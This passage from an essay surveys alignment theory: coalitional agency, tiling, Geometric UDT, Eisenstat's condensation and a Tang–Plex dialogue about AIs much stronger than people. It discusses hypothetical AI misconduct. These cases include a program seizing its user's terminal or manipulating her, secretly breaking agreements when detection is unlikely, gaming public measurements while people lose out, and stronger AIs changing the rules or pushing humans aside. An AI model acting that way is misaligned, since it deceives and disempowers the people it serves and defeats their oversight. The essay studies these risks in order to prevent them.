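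Even a coalition whose members all keep their word can become worse at making decisions. The economist Robin Hanson has described how organizations rot as the boundaries between their parts break down. Ngo admits that coalitional agency encourages this, because it lets many subagents weigh in on every decision. Five subagents form 10 pairs that may need to negotiate, and 50 subagents form 1,225. Ngo suggests giving subagents clearly separate responsibilities or reorganizing them from time to time, but subagents may not trust a reorganization that comes from above. One reader of Ngo's essay thinks separate responsibilities are part of the problem, because subagents compete to find ways around the boundaries. The reader thinks they might reach better compromises if everyone could weigh in.

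*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to share complicated values, so they fall back on the one purpose everybody can agree on, keeping the group going. Its examples include communist states that turned to nationalism. A few cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence. But if the conjecture is right, a growing coalition could lose its values without any member breaking an agreement.

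In his follow-up essay, *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, Ngo asks which coalitions recover from conflict. He calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents don't cause conflicts inside them. For example, a country divided between east and west may fight a civil war, but each half can still govern itself and make peace. If the two groups live in the same streets instead, a national settlement leaves everyone living among former enemies.

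A coalition can also suppress conflict from above, so that it acts consistently while the disagreement continues at lower levels. Ngo thinks this worsens the average outcome but reduces variation, so it suits agents that couldn't survive a large loss. For agents in a safer position, he favors letting subagents express what they want, protected by "peace treaties" in which the larger subagents agree not to exploit conflicts inside one another. One reader objects that members should sometimes take sides in these conflicts, as when a manager is embezzling or a virus has taken over part of a body. Ngo doesn't yet have a precise definition of well-foundedness.

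### Whether agents need parts

Cole Wyeth, a critic of Ngo's view, denies that all agents have to consist of subagents, because each subagent would then need subagents of its own, without end. An ordinary chess engine has no subagents and searches for moves with a fixed scoring rule. A working approximation of AIXI learns a variety of games while keeping its beliefs separate from its reward. Wyeth also thinks that pressure to perform turns subagents into mere components. For example, the Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialized organisms that work together so closely that it looks and acts like one animal.

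Ngo replies that the division ends at subagents with very simple tasks. One that picks up a cup might have a utility of 1 for success within the next second, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He accepts that coalitions and agents like AIXI become alike in the limit of perfect planning, but he thinks an agent short of that limit needs parts that don't share all their concepts. When a planning subagent produces a clever and convoluted plan, another should be able to object that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the mistake using the planner's concepts.

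Wyeth also argues that a coalition is unstable, because its members could always pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo answers that a random leader is far from Pareto-optimal. In the ballot example, it would give each member 0.5 instead of 0.7. He concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, but expects those that do to fall behind the rest. Wyeth has since come to doubt that the standard theory of belief and utility is a complete account of intelligence, but he still isn't convinced that coalitions are the right replacement.

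Another critic points out that a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. It would get the benefits of a coalition without being built from parts. Ngo compares this to the claim that economics doesn't need companies because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. Companies are useful because one personnel policy can replace thousands of contracts. The critic agrees but says this is no reason to define individuals as companies. The critic seems right about the definition. Ngo can drop the claim about all agents and still ask how a coalition should decide.

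The most serious objection for tiling is that conflict among limited, imperfectly rational subagents is hard to predict, so it's hard to prove anything about where the coalition will end up. The reader who raises this objection wants a theory that helps people build agents with stable goals, but grants that no other theory of limited agents has solved the problem either.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit shares Ngo's interest in agents made of agents but wants stricter mathematics, in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and can't become a member of a larger one. Kulveit also wants a theory that can describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at its employees' expense, and eventually express what it would mean for the whole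 to be kind to its parts.

The auction comes close to meeting the first requirement. The agent that runs it supplies a choice and an estimate, as a hypothesis does, so the agent could bid in a larger auction. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs slightly more computation than the class of hypotheses it covers. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Each level in a hierarchy of auctions therefore needs slightly more computation than the one below. The ballot fits less well because its members have utility functions, while its output is a set of probabilities.

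A reviewer of Kulveit's essay proposes that a group counts as an agent if some combination of beliefs and a utility function makes what the group did its uniquely best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each player passes this test alone, because tossing is the best choice for someone who believes the other would otherwise outguess them, but the pair fails because no utility function ranks a toss above all its possible results. A coalition that draws a random ballot between two options would fail for the same reason, so either the test is too strict for coalitions or such a coalition isn't a single agent.

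## Alignment as the forming of a coalition

A person who gains a capable AI partner is in some ways like an agent that upgrades itself. Suppose the owner of the delivery firm used to plan the routes by hand and now plans them with the van program, which lets her do far more than she could alone. If we treat the two as one enlarged agent, alignment becomes the tiling question of whether that agent still pursues what she cared about. On this view, an AI system is aligned when it and the people it works with form a coalition that serves values they share and can all accept.

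This view combines ideas from several people. Demski and colleagues use the same definition of trust for a later version of an agent and for an AI system that people have built, so alignment can be compared with self-modification. Ngo contributes the idea that agents are coalitions, but *Coalitional agency* draws narrower conclusions about alignment. It concludes that an AI's existing goals may stop it from becoming a squiggle-maximizer, and that human oversight could shift the balance among an AI's subagents even if the AI could evade that oversight. A subagent that shares human goals could warn people about the others, and this ability may give it more influence within the AI even if it never warns anyone.

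The comparison with self-modification isn't exact. When the van program installs a new planner, the old one is gone, but the owner remains after she gains a partner. She can keep checking the program's work, and the two can also come into conflict. She also built the program, whereas the delivery firms already existed when they considered a joint program. Ngo says Garrabrant convinced him that he had been confusing the idea that an agent has obligations to agents that already exist with the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones. He mainly means the obligations, so an AI that people built could still have obligations to them.

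### Helping an incoherent user

The argument closest to this view is in *Is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent*, an essay from April 2025 that cites both Ngo and Demski. It describes alignment as a type of rationality enhancement, in which an AI system works with a user to find out what the user would prefer on reflection. It doesn't describe the user and the AI as a coalition or discuss values that the two share. It mentions Ngo's idea only when discussing the user, whose subagents may want different things.

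The essay begins with two problems. It's hard to locate any chosen concept, such as "human values", inside a system whose ontology is rich enough for powerful learning, and human values may not be a well-defined concept. The essay proposes to avoid the first problem by accepting a harder version of the second. It follows Demski's suggestion that designers have the AI learn the preferences someone expresses through a particular terminal. A terminal is easy to identify, but different people may use it, and the AI may take control of it.

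Suppose the van program could replace the owner at the terminal with someone who approves of everything. A program that judged this plan by the owner's present preferences would reject it, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent rejects a utility function that is always 1. But the van program obeys whoever is at the terminal, so it may treat the owner's and the new user's preferences as a single set that was always inconsistent. A carelessly designed program would then have a reason to resolve the inconsistency in favor of whoever is easiest to please.

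The essay argues that this may not be a fundamentally new problem. Family, friends, culture and governments already shape what people want, often deliberately, so several agents always have some control over the terminal. The AI should find the agents that the user endorses and serve a combination of their interests. One suggested method is to identify the dominant subagent, "hopefully the human user", and fill in the gaps in its preferences.

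Dominance seems a poor test when the AI is one of the influences. A program that advised the owner every day for ten years might become the strongest influence on what she typed, and the method would then fill in the program's preferences instead of hers. The essay says her preferences should be free to change as she learns, but not because the AI manipulates her. It doesn't say how to tell the two apart. It says easy versions of the problem should be solvable. The easiest is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI helps a person while learning the person's goals. But methods that work in small, well-defined environments may fail, the essay says, for an AI with a rich ontology and many sophisticated ways to influence people.

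### Values that both sides can work with

In a coalition, the AI has to know the owner's values, and the owner has to be able to rely on their agreement. Both sides must be able to state the shared values, compare them with their own, and check whether the other side is serving the shared values. Suppose the owner wants good service without exhausting her drivers. She first has to say what counts as exhausting. She and the AI then have to find the cases in which they would choose differently, such as a route that saves 20 minutes by skipping a break. Afterwards, she needs a way to check whether the drivers got their breaks.

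How much checking she needs depends on what each side stands to lose. Let g be the program's gain from secretly breaking the agreement, L its loss if she finds out and stops cooperating, and d the probability that she finds out. The program has a selfish reason to keep the agreement only if

d · L > g

If g is 2 and L is 50, she has to catch more than 4 percent of violations. A more capable program may be better at hiding violations, which lowers d, and may depend on her less, which lowers L. She may therefore be able to enforce an agreement in the first year but not in the tenth, even though neither side's values have changed.

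Values that are easy to check may also leave out much of what people care about. "Every driver finishes by six" is easy to check, but a program could satisfy it by making the drivers work without a break until then. Demski is therefore interested in quantilization, in which an agent limits how hard it optimizes an imperfect measure. For example, it might pick at random from the best 1 percent of its ordinary options, which makes it less likely to choose a rare plan that exploits a flaw in the measure. *Seeking Collaborators* asks whether there is an appealing version of quantilization for several people with different values.

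### When people don't know their own values

Demski arranges the remaining difficulties as a series of harder problems. The first is value uncertainty. CIRL allows the AI to be uncertain about what people want, but it assumes that people know what they want. Demski wants to combine CIRL with open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent follow a prior that it doesn't yet know. An AI could then align itself with people who are still working out their values. He suspects that this would also solve corrigibility, but he hasn't proved it.

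UDT has trouble learning values because it never updates. Demski's essay *Geometric UDT* gives the example of an AI whose designers have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities. People value either rainbows or puppies, and the AI will see which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth 0.

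The best policy depends on whether people also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. Demski calls values of this kind "nosy neighbors". If people value puppies in this way, they count the puppies that the AI would make in the possible world where people value rainbows, as well as those in their own. The average values are then as follows:

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
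| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own world, UDT makes what they value, as we hope. If they care about both worlds, UDT always makes rainbows, even after seeing that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the two possibilities as parties to a Nash bargain. The fallback policy, π₀, is whatever an ordinary agent that updates would do. With E₁ as the expected utility if people value rainbows and E₂ as the expected utility if they value puppies, the AI picks the policy π that maximizes

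(E₁(π) − E₁(π₀)) · (E₂(π) − E₂(π₀))

while leaving neither side worse off than under the fallback. In the example, the fallback gives people 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Any extra rainbows would come at the expense of puppies, so there is nothing to trade, and the AI makes what people value. The average falls from 100 to 95, but people who value puppies no longer end up with nothing.

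When trade is possible, the AI may end up making rainbows for people who value puppies, which is a strange result. Suppose that in the world where people value puppies, the AI's resources could produce either 60 units' worth of puppies or 100 units' worth of rainbows, and that in the world where people value rainbows, these numbers are reversed. Under the fallback, each side gets 60. If the AI makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, each side gets 100, so the product of the gains is 40 · 40 = 1,600, the highest possible. People in the puppy world benefit from this trade only if they care about puppies in a world that never came about. To protect people who don't, the designers would have to include them as a separate possibility.

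One reader argues that if people would care equally about both worlds whichever of the two possible sets of values they have, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees, provided that even odds are the best description of what people want. But he has in mind people who have definite values without knowing what they are, and who would suffer an avoidable catastrophe if the AI ignored the values they actually have.

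But he goes too far in saying that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever these are. In the original example, it gives people who value puppies 90 instead of 0, but people who value rainbows 100 instead of the 200 they would get under ordinary UDT. People can still know that it does at least as well for them as an AI that updates, provided that the list of possibilities includes their true values.

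A long list causes another problem. Suppose it includes the possibility that people love puppies and the possibility that they hate them exactly as much. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so at least one factor in the product is zero in every policy that leaves none of the possibilities worse off. The AI would be indifferent even to a change that benefited all the other possibilities and didn't affect these two. If every possibility on the list has an exact opposite, no policy can benefit one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to consider a very broad range of goals. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of possibilities, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. Choosing its members would require knowing something about human values in advance.

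### Members with different values and concepts

The next problem in Demski's series is value plurality, where one AI serves several people whose values differ. Critch's theorem about members who bet their influence covers part of this problem. Demski would like to extend it to people who don't fully know what they want or believe. He would also give the traders in a logical inductor their own values, so that the market represents what they want as well as what they believe. Ngo's design keeps beliefs and values separate, with a market for beliefs and a vote for values.

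Critch also assumes that all the members describe the world using the same concepts. Demski calls the problem of dropping this assumption ontology plurality. His own ideas about it are still vague. One is a market in which new kinds of shares can appear as members form new concepts. The most developed work is Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which Demski reviews in *Condensation*.

The theory is about how to organize information so that it's easy to use. Demski illustrates it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest asks one or more questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

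Suppose guests ask the van company how long a trip will take and where heavy vans can cross the river. Each answer needs the same 20 pages of road maps and 5 pages of its own. The company could organize these pages in several ways:

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One notebook with everything | 30 | 30 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the maps | 25 | 50 |
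| A shared notebook of maps and two short notebooks | 25 | 30 |

The shared notebook is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the guests ask. It also contains something like a concept, because the two questions have the road network in common.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* points out that dividing a model of the world into concepts often seems arbitrary because it can depend on one's starting assumptions. Eisenstat's main theorem limits this freedom by showing that any two sufficiently efficient ways of organizing the same information will contain approximately matching variables. For example, two people who study a long series of flips of one biased coin should both arrive at a variable for its bias, whatever they call it, and can then translate between their concepts.

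If the owner and the van program both organized their information well, they could have a common language for their agreement. Eisenstat's theorem gives a reason to expect their concepts to match, whereas De Blanc's method for translating goals used a standard that he chose himself. According to *Condensation and relevance*, people can answer typical questions from small parts of well-organized information, so the owner might also be able to check a claim without reading everything the program knows.

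The theorem assumes that both sides organize information efficiently and to answer the same questions. A program that only answers questions about roads may have no concept of a tired driver. The theory also allows new concepts that nobody could define in terms of the old ones, and a much more capable program would probably have many of these. The owner might have to learn a lot before she had concepts to match them. Even a perfect translation would only ensure that she and the program meant the same thing by their words, and wouldn't make the program care about tired drivers.

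### What a tiling theorem for coalitions would have to show

A coalition of the owner and the program needs trust in both directions. She must have no wish to rewrite the program, and the program must have no wish to interfere with her decisions, even though it could. A full tiling theorem would have to show that:

- Each member, judging by its own values, prefers keeping the coalition to leaving it or rewriting its rules.
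- This covers changes to how the members vote, bargain and check on one another, since a strong member could use these to take control.
- It remains true after one member has become far more capable and the others can no longer predict what it will do.
- It remains true as the members learn more about their values and acquire new concepts.

Several existing results come close to parts of this:

| Result | What it shows | Where it stops |
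| --- | --- | --- |
| Third UDT theorem of Demski and colleagues | An agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself | One agent, one utility function, and rewrites of one response at a time |
| Critch's theorem on betting influence | Members with different beliefs and goals can agree on a Pareto-optimal policy at the start | A member whose predictions fail may want to leave |
| Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem on repeated games | Two learning agents can settle into cooperation even if one considers far more hypotheses | The rules of the game never change |
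| *Geometric UDT* | Each possible set of values does at least as well as under an AI that updates | The parties are possibilities inside one AI and can't leave |
| Eisenstat's theorem on concepts | Two efficient ways of organizing information have matching concepts | The theory says nothing about what the agents want |

We can't combine these results into the full theorem, because their assumptions conflict. The UDT theorem requires a single utility function, while Critch's is about members with different ones. Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to the case of unequal capability, but the main danger to the owner from a program much smarter than she is would be that it changes the rules.

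Alignment is harder still in a world with many people and many powerful AIs. Demski wants some assurance that AIs with different values will cooperate instead of destroying what they are fighting over. Game theory provides little assurance, because when cooperation can be stable, almost any other pattern of behavior usually can be too, including some in which nobody gets what they want. Demski hopes that Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, will give AIs a more robust way to cooperate by reasoning about one another.

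### What the stronger members gain from the weaker

The main objection to the coalition view is that a much stronger member gains little by keeping the bargain. With several AIs, we can put a limit on what people can expect. Suppose the owner and two AI systems together can produce 100, which they can divide as they like, and the two AIs could produce 95 without her. If she gets more than 5, the AIs would do better to leave and form a coalition of their own. In general, her share is safe only if

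owner's share ≤ (what everyone produces together) − (what the AIs produce without her)

If the AIs learn to produce the full 100 by themselves, the limit falls to zero. Her own resources don't protect her if the AIs are strong enough to take them. The calculation assumes that the AIs care only about what they receive. If they also care about what happens to her, they lose something by leaving her out, and the limit rises. So a bargain between people and much stronger AIs requires the AIs to share people's values, or to have some reason to keep commitments they could gain by breaking.

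Ngo's answer relies on commitments. He responds to the worry that coalitions break down among agents much smarter than people by arguing that greater intelligence makes more kinds of mutually beneficial bargain possible. He hopes that AIs will treat people the way capable agents can treat their past selves, whose wishes become easy to satisfy, but he warns against wishful thinking about this.

One reader of *Coalitional agency* offers the Persian and Roman empires as historical support. Both were known for respecting the customs of the peoples they absorbed, who sometimes got better guarantees than they could have expected on their own. The reader expects evolution to favor coalition builders, since well-organized coalitions can spot power-seeking agents and destroy them early. But the reader admits that the Roman offer was for those who surrendered, and that a coalition of superintelligent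 AIs might respect human values no more than we respect the values of ants. The empires also gained taxes and soldiers from the peoples they absorbed, so they aren't examples of honoring a bargain with someone who has nothing left to offer.

### The dialogue between Audrey Tang and Plex

SayIt's *2025-10-20 Conversation with plex* (2025) records a discussion of this problem between Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade. Plex argues that a stronger agent sees further ahead and can steer toward situations where it can steer even better, and that far more capable AIs will soon push people aside unless people have strong protection. Plex connects this with the tiling problem. Someone who used Claude 7 to build Claude 8 might accidentally remove part of what made Claude 7 friendly, and after a few such steps the AIs might no longer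 care much about people.

Tang answers with the example of mitochondria, which were once independent organisms and now live inside larger cells. They still have agency in some sense, and the cell represents them. Tang thinks this kind of merger may be more stable than looser cooperation, which tends to end with one party taking over. Plex replies that AIs that reduced or ignored human input would outcompete the rest, because people would be an unnecessary appendage. The biology gives Plex some support. Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy, and people in a coalition with much stronger AIs might have nothing comparable to offer.

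Plex's argument about competition is also the best reply to Ngo's point that old commitments become easy to keep. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the resources needed to look after people grow. Suppose two AIs each start with 100 units of resources and double them every period, but one first sets aside 1 unit each time to look after people. It will never be more than 2 percent behind its rival, because 1 unit soon becomes a trivial share of its resources. If it instead sets aside 2 percent each time, it will have only 13 percent as much as its rival after 100 periods, and 0.2 percent after 300. Ngo's argument therefore works for fixed promises but not for a promise of a constant share of resources.

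Fixed promises have a weakness too, because agents competing for power may do only the minimum needed to keep them. Plex's example is the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent Minds run ships full of people. If the Minds competed for power under a rule that each ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans, Plex would expect them to comply using as few resources as possible. Tang compares this to keeping a garden with plastic plants. Plex thinks the Culture turns out well because its Minds have something like merged values and would unite to stop any Mind that turned cruel. Tang agrees that a caring community will lose to an aggressor that nobody can punish.

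They disagree more about how to reach such a state. Tang would first align the recommendation systems people already use, then use them to help communities coordinate. These communities could later build AIs that Tang calls Kamis, local stewards that each care only about their own community. Plex likes every step except the last. Plex argues that a fairly powerful AI with some control over its own design would tend to become more capable and influential, so its limits wouldn't last.

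Tang hopes that people will come to see unlimited AIs as irresponsible, as they did with Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex objects that Freon had good replacements, while unlimited AIs would earn much more than limited ones. Tang responds that the replacements weren't ready when governments agreed to phase Freon out, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. This is a fair point about technology, but it doesn't address profit. A company that switched refrigerants could keep selling refrigerators, while one that limited its AI might lose its market to a competitor. Plex adds that companies can move toward unlimited systems gradually, and that hiding this is much easier for them than detecting it is for others.

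Tang suggests public measurements of what people want, so that everyone can see when AI systems start to depart from it. Plex thinks this would help for a time, but that sufficiently capable AIs would learn to make the measurements look good while people lost out in ways nobody had thought to measure. Keeping the measurements reliable would require something close to solving moral philosophy. Tang thinks that problem is fairly easy within a single community, which can settle its own questions and pass only the remaining conflicts to a higher level. Plex worries that each local decision could look good while the whole system moved toward something few of its members would have accepted at the start.

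When Plex asks what would stop people from losing influence, Tang says that human communities are already the superintelligence we are looking for. Tang thinks an AI should act like a coach or facilitator and have a duty to the relationships between people instead of to any one person's preferences. Tang draws on Ben Goertzel's idea of coherent blended volition, in which people gradually combine what they want without averaging it. Plex still suspects that the result after two centuries would horrify someone alive today.

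Tang and Plex come closest to agreeing on when to stop. Tang says a well-coordinated society that found it couldn't take the next step safely would stay where it was, and Plex agrees that this would count as winning. Such a society wouldn't yet need a theorem about coalitions with much stronger members, but it would have to recognize that it lacked one before anyone built the stronger member.
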